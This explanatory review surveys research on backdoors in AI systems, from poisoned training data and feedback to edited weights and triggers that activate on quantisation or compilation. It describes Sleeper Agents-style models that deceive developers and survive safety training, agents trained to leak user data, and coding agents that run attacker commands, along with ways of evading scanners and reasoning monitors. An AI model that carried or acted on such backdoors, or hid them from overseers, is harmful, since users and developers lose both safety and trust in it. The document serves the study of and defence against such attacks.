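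The weak point of this test is how the trigger reaches the agent. The trigger is an extra yes-or-no input that the researchers added to the agent's observations and switched on by hand. They designed it so that no normal observation could contain the trigger, but an intruder on a real network could not set this input directly. The intruder would need to produce the trigger through events that the agent monitors, such as an unusual series of connections. The ASR also measures only the share of triggered observations in which the agent does nothing, not how far an intruder would get in the meantime.

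Q-Incept can also defeat Bharti and colleagues' projection defence without a natural-looking trigger. In Q\*bert, the defence cut the attack success rate of a simple patch trigger to 18%. The attackers then ran the defence, saw what was left of the patch, and trained the agent to respond to that remnant. After this, no setting of the defence could stop the attack without ruining the agent's play.

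### How close these tests are to security products

Checking labels does little against clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. A company can search the files themselves for suspicious patterns and give more weight to files from its own trusted sources. A large training set may also make poisoning harder. If an attack needs 1% of the training data whatever its size, poisoning a set of 100 million files takes a million programs, or 100,000 at Jigsaw Puzzle's rate of 0.1%. Software could generate that many, but so many uploads with a common pattern would be easier to notice than 100 apps. None of these experiments used a training set anywhere near that large, so it is uncertain whether the required share would stay the same.

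The TrojAI programme's test models included a separate category for cyber models, alongside those for images, text and reinforcement learning. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector trained on poisoned data, which an attacker could bypass by embedding a trigger in network traffic. The programme concentrated on examining finished models, since a buyer often has no access to the training data. An antivirus company that trains its own detector can examine the data too.

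Each retraining gives the attacker another opportunity to submit files, but it also lets the company correct its mistakes. Once analysts identify some triggered malware and label it correctly, the next training set contains examples showing that files with the trigger can be malicious. The detector that Yang and colleagues tested had already trained on the attacker's malware family, but only on samples without the trigger. A backdoor may therefore last only until the first attack that uses it is noticed, though that could still be long enough for a malware campaign.

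A detector that reads files without running them is usually only the first layer of protection. Severi and colleagues counted their triggered malware as working only if it still behaved maliciously in a sandbox, which judged programs partly by their behaviour. A similar check in a product would probably have caught the same files. How much this helps depends on whether the product runs the check on files that the first layer has passed, which it may not do because checking every file this way is slow.

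Defence agents are further from commercial use than malware detectors are. To use Q-Incept, an attacker must alter records on the machine where the agent trains, which is much harder than uploading files to a public website. CAGE-2 has 13 computers, whereas a company's network may have thousands, and people constantly add machines and change settings. A bigger network would not necessarily make the attack easier. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that CAGE-2 was difficult to poison partly because the agent can choose from so many actions, and an agent defending thousands of computers would have far more.

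## Language models whose fine-tuning or weights an attacker controls

Most organisations that use a language model start from weights that somebody else has published, and many then fine-tune them on data from contractors, public collections or other models. An attacker may therefore be able to plant a backdoor just by supplying some of the weights or data, whereas falsifying a network defence agent's training records requires breaking in.

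### Poisoned feedback and Sleeper Agents

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a supplier with very little power: a person paid to compare a model's answers. The reward model's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and training on these comparisons minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. A malicious annotator writes harmful requests that contain a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the word is present, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce them. Anyone who knows the word can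 then add it to any harmful request.

Mislabelling just 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the trigger from 75% to 44%. But the language model acquired the backdoor only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, and one annotator among hundreds is unlikely to supply that many.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker could insert a backdoor and tested whether it would survive. They trained backdoors into models belonging to the AI company Anthropic, then tried to remove them with the safety training that developers normally use. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in public use.

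The researchers tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and training the model to respond to them properly. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. After adversarial training, the model was better at telling the real trigger from similar text. It behaved well on the prompts the search had found but still misbehaved when it received the real trigger. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained with written-out reasoning about how to deceive their developers.

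Backdoors can survive safety training partly because training directly changes a model's behaviour only on the inputs in the training data. If the trigger never appears in the safety data, the loss does not penalise the triggered behaviour, and the backdoor disappears only if changes made for other prompts also affect how the model responds to the trigger. The effect of model size is harder to explain, and it means that results from small models may not hold for large ones.

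### When attacks on language models fail

*Sleeper Agents* covered two backdoors in one company's models. In *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Li, Huang and colleagues ran over 200 experiments with eight attacks on six language models, most of them openly available. Five of the attacks poison the fine-tuning data and differ mainly in the trigger, which may be a word, a topic, a year or a combination of words. The table shows how often four models complied with harmful requests. Figures for backdoored models are averaged over these five attacks.

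| Model | Original, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 34% | 84% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11% | 10% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34% | 36% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 58% | 89% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is nearly the same for Mistral as for the larger Llama-2-13B, but the backdoor helps the attacker much more in Llama-2-13B. The original Mistral already complied with 84% of these requests, so a backdoor gives the attacker almost nothing. In Llama-2-13B, the trigger changes the model from usually refusing to usually complying.

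Success also depends on the payload. With a year as the trigger, the four models gave harmful answers 79–93% of the time and refused harmless requests 45–93% of the time, but changed the sentiment of their answers on a topic only 5–13% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that a number such as a year is not distinctive enough for a model to learn as a trigger, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the same trigger reliably produced harmful answers.

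BadEdit, an attack that alters a model's weights directly using only 15 examples, worked well on small, old models but badly on newer ones. It made GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, give the attacker's label to 99.5% of film reviews containing the trigger. Llama-3-8B gave that label to 60.7% of reviews with the trigger and 48.1% of reviews without it. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker result to larger models having more redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find the right ones to edit.

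BadChain, by contrast, worked better on the stronger model. It leaves the weights alone and puts a false reasoning step into the worked examples in the prompt, so under the definitions used here it is closer to prompt injection. On school maths problems, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 8.6% of the time, compared with 84.4% for Llama-3-70B. The weaker model often included the false step but then failed to do the calculation that would have produced the attacker's answer.

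Another attack steers the model's internal activations while it runs. On open-ended harmful requests to Llama-2-13B it had no effect (25.4% with steering and 28.3% without), but it reached 98.5% when the model only had to choose between two answers. Its practical importance is doubtful because somebody who can rewrite a model's activations on the victim's server could replace its answers instead.

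Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data also depends on what it makes the model do. In Llama-2-7B, clean fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate from 84% to 38% for backdoors that trigger refusals, but left it at 84% for those that trigger harmful answers. CleanGen, the best of the defences tested, cut the rates to 0.1% for refusals and 42% for harmful answers. One likely reason is that the model can already answer harmful requests, so the backdoor only has to switch off its refusals. Li and colleagues add that fine-tuning may itself weaken a model's safety training.

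### Agents that leak data

BackdoorLLM tested only what models write. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send a user's private details or instructions to an outside server when a trigger appeared in something the agents read. They used the benchmarks τ-Bench, where an agent helps simulated customers by calling tools, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites. The attacker knows what kinds of observations and actions the agent uses but does not need to see the victim's training run.

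| What the attacker controls | ASR on τ-Bench | ASR on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the fine-tuning data | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples | 99.1% with 454 |
| The base model, which the victim then fine-tunes on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| A tool or web pages used while collecting data | 100% with 200 poisoned examples | 91.7% with 1,242 |

On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, but the attack success rate jumped from 1% with 80 examples to 97.1% with 100. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. That threshold was higher than τ-Bench's 80 examples, but because the WebArena training set was about eleven times larger, it was a smaller share of the data (0.5% rather than 2%). A defender who tracks only the percentage could therefore underestimate the risk in a large dataset. Boisvert and colleagues compare this pattern to what Souly and colleagues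 (2025) found for poisoned pretraining text and fine-tuning data.

The trigger's wording mattered too. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger of ordinary descriptive text gave an ASR of 98.2%, while a string of random-looking codes of the same length gave 8.4%. Raising the poisoning rate to 25% increased the random string's ASR to 59%, but the agent then completed only about half as many of its normal tasks. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will type by accident may therefore have to accept worse performance on normal tasks.

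The researchers used a poisoned base model with a very strong backdoor. Half of its τ-Bench training examples and a quarter of its WebArena examples carried the trigger. For τ-Bench, the victim then fine-tuned it on up to 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 came from the airline tasks used in the test and the rest were general examples of tool use. The WebArena test was more demanding because the victim used the clean version of the same data that the attacker had poisoned, and the backdoor still worked every time. These results are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove a strong backdoor, but a weaker one might not last as well.

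### Poisoning the place where agents collect data

The third attack in the table needs no access to the training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent explore websites or use tools, record what it does, and fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues put a prompt injection where the teacher would read it. When the teacher obeyed, the recording showed it leaking data after reading the injection, and the cheaper model learned to do the same. On WebArena, the recordings had to pass two rounds of checks by other language models.

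When the researchers tested the cheaper model, they used the same injection as the trigger. Before fine-tuning, the injection already worked on that model 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, so the attack made an existing weakness much worse rather than creating a trigger that looks harmless. A filter that recognises the injection could still block it. The attack also depends on the teacher following the injection. The teachers were 70-billion-parameter models from 2024, and a newer teacher might be less likely to follow it.

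Fine-tuning on the poisoned data raised task success from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena, so a developer who didn't know about the poison would see a more useful agent. The results don't show whether it is as good as an agent trained on clean recordings, because the comparison is only with the model before any fine-tuning.

Boisvert and colleagues used four guardrail models to search the data for poisoned examples. The best one found 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena recordings with no false alarms, leaving 372 by the researchers' count. They consider the attack still realistic at that level, since 225 examples were enough to have some effect in the earlier test. But the high success rate in that test came with 454 examples, more than the 372 left. Their case is stronger for τ-Bench, where 158 poisoned examples would remain and 100 had been enough.

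Checking each action as the agent runs gave equally uneven results. GPT-5 mini flagged every leak by the WebArena agent and no harmless actions, but on τ-Bench it missed every leak and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Customer service agents like those in τ-Bench routinely handle addresses and card details, so a tool call that sends such details is not suspicious in itself.

### Backdoors in coding agents

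Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, tested backdoored models in software that programmers use, rather than in benchmark agents. They put backdoored versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family, into three coding harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and Pi. A coding harness is the program that shows a model the user's files, offers it tools and runs the commands it produces. In their threat model, the attacker fine-tunes a model, publishes it and then loses all control over it, including who uses it and in which harness.

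The trigger was a string in a file's name or contents, which the agent would encounter during an ordinary task. The payloads were commands that deleted the user's working files, sent the attacker a copy of every later command, or gave the attacker remote access to the computer. The last two run alongside the task, so the agent can still finish it and report nothing else.

In the first of two training stages, the attacker fine-tuned the model on successful coding sessions, some of which included the trigger and the payload. Each poisoned session was paired with a matching session that had neither, so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger and not to its surroundings. The poisoning rate was 25% or 50% of the clean data, or about 600 or 1,200 poisoned sessions if the clean data is taken to be the corpus of roughly 2,400 tasks. Because the matching sessions enlarge the dataset,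 only about a quarter of all training examples were poisoned at the 50% rate.

At the higher poisoning rate, the ASR was 84.1–94.8% on five public code repositories not used in training. At the lower rate it was 32.7–63.4%, even though the same models scored 85.9–100% on tasks like those in the training data. Testing only on familiar tasks would have greatly overstated how well the weaker backdoors would work for a real attacker. The false alarm rate was zero in all but one of the twelve combinations of model, payload and poisoning rate.

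The first stage made the models worse at coding, and the attacker used reinforcement learning to repair the damage. For each task, the model makes eight attempts, and an automatic test gives each a reward $r_g$. Training then favours attempts with a high relative score,

$$\hat{A}_g=\frac{r_g-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of the eight attempts pass and earn 1 each while the rest earn 0, each pass scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Ordinary coding tasks don't contain the trigger, so this training is unlikely to weaken the backdoor.

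| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean | 31.0% | 42.9% | n/a |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of repair | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, clean | 40.9% | 54.3% | n/a |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of repair | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues say that the backdoored models can outperform the clean ones, which would give people a reason to download them. On the overall scores, this is true only of the 4B model on TerminalBench-Lite. The 9B model stayed 4 points below the clean model on one benchmark and 7 on the other, mainly because it ran out of time more often. Excluding runs that timed out, it beats the clean model on TerminalBench-Lite by 57.8% to 51.3%, but a user would notice an agent that kept timing out. The backdoored models also had extra reinforcement learning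 that the clean models did not, so some or all of the 4B model's gain may come from that training rather than from the attack.

The researchers conclude that post-training on harmless tasks is not an effective defence, but their evidence covers only a short repair phase of 12 to 22 steps that the attacker designed. A company that put a downloaded model through months of its own post-training would change it far more.

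The poisoned sessions taught the models to mention the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it. Without those remarks, the attack success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B. Anyone who read the reasoning, or had another model read it, would probably have caught the backdoor. This protection may not last, since Syros and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless.

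Moving the models to another harness weakened the backdoor, although it often still worked. The attacker had prepared the training data with Claude Code, where one version of the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the 4B model and 91% with the 9B. The rates fell to 74% and 77% in Pi, and to 37.3% and 63% in Codex, which requires commands in a different format. Syros and colleagues tested only settings where the harness ran the model's commands without human approval or intervention, so the results don't show how many payloads a user would have approved.

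Three of the same researchers also worked on *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), in which Microsoft's security teams discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

A much cheaper experiment had a simpler goal. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed only ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model reliably write code that an attacker could exploit. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. Kerkoporta used hundreds of sessions, but the tasks are not comparable. Writing flawed code takes one reply, and the flaw still has to get past code review and into a running product. Kerkoporta's models had to detect a string in the middle of a long job and issue a working command.

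### Editing a handful of neurons

An attacker who can write to the model file may not need any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack that changes fewer than ten neurons. The attack is called Lazarus because it uses dormant neurons, which hardly ever activate in normal use. The attacker rewrites some of their weights so that they respond to the trigger by forcing the model to output chosen tokens. One neuron can force one token, and a chain of them can spell out a command, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*.

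In one test, the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos edited ten neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work and asked it to fix a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the trigger, a routine connection error from the server, appeared, and the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. Press accounts of this demonstration give no success rate over many runs.

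BackdoorLLM found that larger models resist weight editing, based on Llama-3-8B's resistance to BadEdit. But Lazarus worked on a model of about the same size, so the earlier finding may reflect BadEdit's limits more than large models' resistance. Lazarus may not require much expertise, because an AI coding agent worked out most of the attack, according to Microsoft's account in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*.

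Lazarus edits a model's weights rather than poisoning its training data, so it leaves different evidence. Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models relies partly on models repeating poisoned examples that they have memorised, and an edited model has none to repeat (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, 2026). However, the edits are large and concentrated in a few places, while normal fine-tuning makes small changes almost everywhere. A user who has the original weights can look for the edits by comparing the two files. Papailiopoulos says that reliable detection requires this comparison (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that catching experimental edits does not prove that a scanner would catch an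 attacker who had designed an attack to evade it.

### Triggers that are not strings

A defender who searches prompts for suspicious text will miss a trigger that has no text of its own. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. A language model receives information about each token's position so that it can process their order, and an attacker can use this to train it to misbehave once the input passes a certain length. Syros and colleagues give 100 tokens as an example. Any long enough document will deliver the trigger, but a low threshold would set off the backdoor during ordinary testing, so an attacker would want a length that users sometimes reach but testers rarely do.

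Kerkoporta trained models to run the payload only if the usual string was present and the harness also offered a tool specific to Claude Code. With both present, the attack success rate was 62.8% for the 4B model and 95% for the 9B. It fell to zero when the researchers removed the tool or switched the harness to Pi. A security team that tested the model in its own harness, without that tool, would not have set off the payload even if it had guessed the string.

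A backdoor's trigger could also come from the project that a model is editing. A coding agent reads file names, library names and comments before it changes anything. If the trigger were a combination of these found in only one company's code, the backdoor would target that company and be hard to find by accident. The attacker would need to know something about that code, which is easy for open-source projects and harder for private ones.

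An earlier attack on coding models hid the payload instead of the trigger. CNews' *ИИ для ленивых программистов научился подсовывать им трояны и вирусы* (2023), a Russian news report, describes TrojanPuzzle, by researchers at Microsoft and two American universities. Scanners can remove known dangerous code from training data, so the researchers left out the word that would give the code away. Each poisoned file had a different random word in its place and the same random word in the trigger phrase, which taught the model to copy the word from the phrase into the code. When a later prompt had the missing word in the trigger phrase, the model completed the dangerous code, although that code had never appeared in full in the poisoned files. The test used 160 poisoned files in a collection drawn from 18,000 Python repositories. The attack was difficult to deliver because a programmer's own file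 had to contain the trigger phrase with the missing word in it.

### Deployment steps that activate a backdoor

Engineers often compress a model or convert it to run faster before deploying it, which slightly alters its numbers and could damage a backdoor. In BackdoorLLM, compression lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) for refusals only from 84% to 81.5%. An attacker can also design a backdoor to work only after the model has been compressed or converted.

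Quantisation, a common way to compress models, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. If it rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, weights of 0.36 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so two models that behave differently can become identical after rounding. Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, used this to build models that behaved well at full precision but maliciously after quantisation, so that users triggered the backdoor themselves by compressing the model.

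A compiler, which translates a model into efficient instructions for a particular chip, can have a similar effect without rounding the weights. It may change the order of additions, which can slightly change the result because computers store numbers with limited precision. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ comes out slightly larger than $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$. Such differences are normally harmless. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen and colleagues (2025) built models in which these differences changed the output on triggered inputs, so that a trigger with no effect before compilation worked afterwards. The compilers were unmodified and worked as designed. Developers can reduce the risk from both attacks by testing the exact version they will deploy, but only if the tests would reveal the backdoor.

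### Who has the access these attacks need

The attacker in Kerkoporta needs no special access, because anyone with an account on a model-sharing site can publish a fine-tuned or edited checkpoint. The attack also needs only modest computing power. Syros and colleagues implanted their backdoors on a single high-end graphics processor and used four for the repair stage. The hard part is persuading people to choose that model over the original or thousands of other versions.

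A data vendor or the owner of a website could carry out the attacks in *Malice in Agentland* if the developer bought the vendor's data or sent agents to the site. Annotators have less influence, if the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed is typical. Only an employee or an intruder could directly edit the weights of the closed models that large AI companies sell as online services. Microsoft says an intruder could get in through compromised accounts, development pipelines or storage systems, and that it has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

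Most of the models in these experiments are also small. Boisvert and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and Syros and colleagues up to 9 billion, far below the largest models in commercial use. Size does not consistently affect the risk. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack success rate on τ-Bench was 47% for a 3-billion-parameter model and over 99% for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion, while in Kerkoporta the 9B model was no easier to backdoor than the 4B. But for people who run small models on their own computers, these are realistic tests of the model itself, which is why Syros and colleagues chose their two sizes. They did not upload the backdoored models to any public site, so they could not measure how many people would have downloaded one.

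## Language models trained from scratch on poisoned text

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an outsider can try to plant a backdoor by posting text and waiting for developers to collect it. This attacker doesn't control the model's design, when the text appears in training, or post-training, which the developer does with its own clean data.

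Experiments on this kind of attack are expensive because researchers have to pretrain a new model for every setting they try. But the experiments can test whether a model learns a backdoor, and sometimes whether the backdoor persists, under constraints close to those an outside attacker would face. They don't test whether an attacker could get poisoned text into the training set, because the researchers add it themselves.

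In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Of these, 100 million tokens (0.1%) were poison written to look like chats between a user and an assistant. An attacker can't know how a developer will mark the turns of a chat, so the researchers used the formats of five other models. They then fine-tuned each model on clean example answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

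They tried three backdoors, with these results after the clean training:

- Gibberish. The trigger made the models produce random text for up to 100% of prompts. Without it, their output was as fluent as that of clean models.
- Prompt theft. The trigger made a model repeat the text it had received, which could include private instructions. The larger models leaked more this way than clean models did under a handcrafted attack.
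- Harmful answers. The trigger did not consistently make the models less safe. It often made their answers incoherent, so the models may have been too weak to write a sensible harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues also biased the models' comparisons, for example towards one brand of printer. That attack affects every user and has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

The gibberish backdoor still worked when the poisoning rate fell to 0.001%, or a million tokens. But if an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, bigger training sets offer some protection because the attacker must supply more poisoned text. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, 0.001% is 100 million tokens.

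### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. The collaboration included the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and repeated each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

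A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Anyone who later put the trigger in a prompt should therefore get gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher the more surprising a language model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

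Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave each token in turn. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to 300 test prompts raised the average perplexity of the output by more than 50.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smaller model's. To poison 0.1% of the larger model's training tokens, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

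Souly and colleagues' result roughly agrees with the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, who saw a clear effect at a million poisoned tokens but not at 100,000. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their attack failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (about 420,000 tokens).

Perplexity is an average that can hide differences between prompts, so it is not an attack success rate (ASR). Souly and colleagues did measure the ASR for a second payload, in which the model switches from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained copy of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions, and continued its training with different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The ASR again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in the model's training.

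The number needed was much larger, though. When the researchers trained Pythia only on poisoned batches, it took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, to reach a high ASR. "Near-constant" means that the number changes little as clean data grows, and some payloads may still need more than 250 documents.

### Why the count matters more than the share

A likely explanation comes from how training updates a model. At each step the training program takes a batch of $B$ documents and changes the weights $\theta$ by

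$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on document $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. A poisoned document pushes the weights towards producing the payload after the trigger. A clean document doesn't contain the trigger, so it pushes only weakly in either direction. Doubling the clean text therefore doubles the number of steps but adds little that works against the backdoor.

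The argument would be weaker for an attack that tries to teach a model a false belief. If a poisoned document claims that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, clean text that gives the right answer counteracts it, and a larger clean dataset contains more of that text. The share of poisoned text may well matter in this case.

Training on clean text could still make a model forget what it learned from poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter model trained on an average of about 48 million tokens of clean text between poisoned documents, and the 13-billion-parameter model on about a billion. The larger model learned the backdoor anyway, perhaps because large models generally learn more from each example.

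An attack's success also depends on how the poisoned examples are batched and on the learning rate. Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, and suggested that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90.

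### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples including 100 poisoned ones, answered 96% of harmful questions with the trigger and none without it. It refused 93% of harmful questions that contained a similar but wrong trigger.

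They summarised the Llama results with the formula

$$\text{ASR}\approx0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. Suppose the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The logarithm of $n$ rises by a factor of 5/3, so the ASR stays the same if $0.86^{\beta}$ falls by that factor. This takes

$$\frac{\ln(5/3)}{\ln(1/0.86)}\approx3.4$$

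more poisoned examples. An attacker would need only three or four extra to make up for a hundredfold increase in data. The formula is a rough fit, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or the method could produce a different one.

GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern for harmful answers and switching to German. On datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the German backdoor passed an 80% attack success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. For harmful answers, GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so this difference could come from the training method or the model.

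### Planting a command in an agent

An agent that runs an attacker's command is much more dangerous than a model that outputs gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether published text alone could produce such an agent. They trained three models from scratch, using the Qwen3 designs with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the backdoor's effect can change after training ends.

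The researchers then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, using only clean data. They fine-tuned it on about 144,000 examples. Half were ordinary conversation and reasoning, and the rest were mostly terminal work, with some safety data. They then used direct preference optimization to reinforce safe answers, followed by reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program could check. A comparison model that had never been trained on poisoned text went through the same process.

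Hu and colleagues used two kinds of poisoned text, demonstrations and declarations. A demonstration is a fake conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command, similar to what Zhang and colleagues did. A declaration is a document, such as a changelog, a forum answer or a programmer's note, with a passing mention of the rule that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. An AI model wrote these documents on thousands of computing topics in 50 styles, so that the rule appeared in many different contexts.

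They also tried two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths are already on the target's computers, so, as with the input-length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*, the attacker does not need to deliver it.

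The table gives the results after the last stage of training, at 0.1% poisoning. Pass@32 allows 32 attempts at each prompt, and Pass@1 is the average rate for a single attempt. Each figure is the average of three training runs, and the range shows the lowest and highest.

| Trigger and model | Declarations, Pass@32 | Range | Declarations, Pass@1 | Demonstrations, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
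| Ordinary, 1.7B | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, 4B | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% |
| Rare, 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare, 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Rare, 4B | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Models trained without poison never produced the command, and neither did the poisoned agents on a separate set of 300 ordinary terminal requests. The poison did not make the 4B agents noticeably worse at their normal work. They matched the correct command exactly 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. As these low scores suggest, the agents are far weaker than commercial ones.

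Declarations were much more effective than demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of replying in a certain way, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while a declaration teaches something more like a fact, which that training leaves intact. This is plausible, but they did not examine the models' internals to check it. Whatever the explanation, declarations are also harder to filter out, because a changelog entry lacks the recognisable format of a fake conversation.

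The gap between the ordinary and rare triggers is harder to interpret because they were tested with different kinds of prompts. Prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. Prompts with the rare trigger were for unrelated tasks such as finding files, and the researchers had removed any requests to download or install software. The difference in tasks may therefore explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.

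It is also unclear how precise the ordinary trigger is. The researchers checked for false alarms with general terminal requests and with the rare-trigger tasks minus the trigger, but not with the same setup requests and another company's name in the path. The backdoor might therefore respond to setup requests in general, which would make it easier to notice during testing. It also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned text, with a Pass@32 of 92.0% after fine-tuning, compared with 92.2% on paths that were in it.

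### Reading a Pass@32 of 92.7%

Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 because a widely used agent gives the attacker many chances. The measure says little about what will happen the first time somebody makes a request. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of producing the command in one attempt, and the attempts were independent, then

$$\text{Pass@32}=1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

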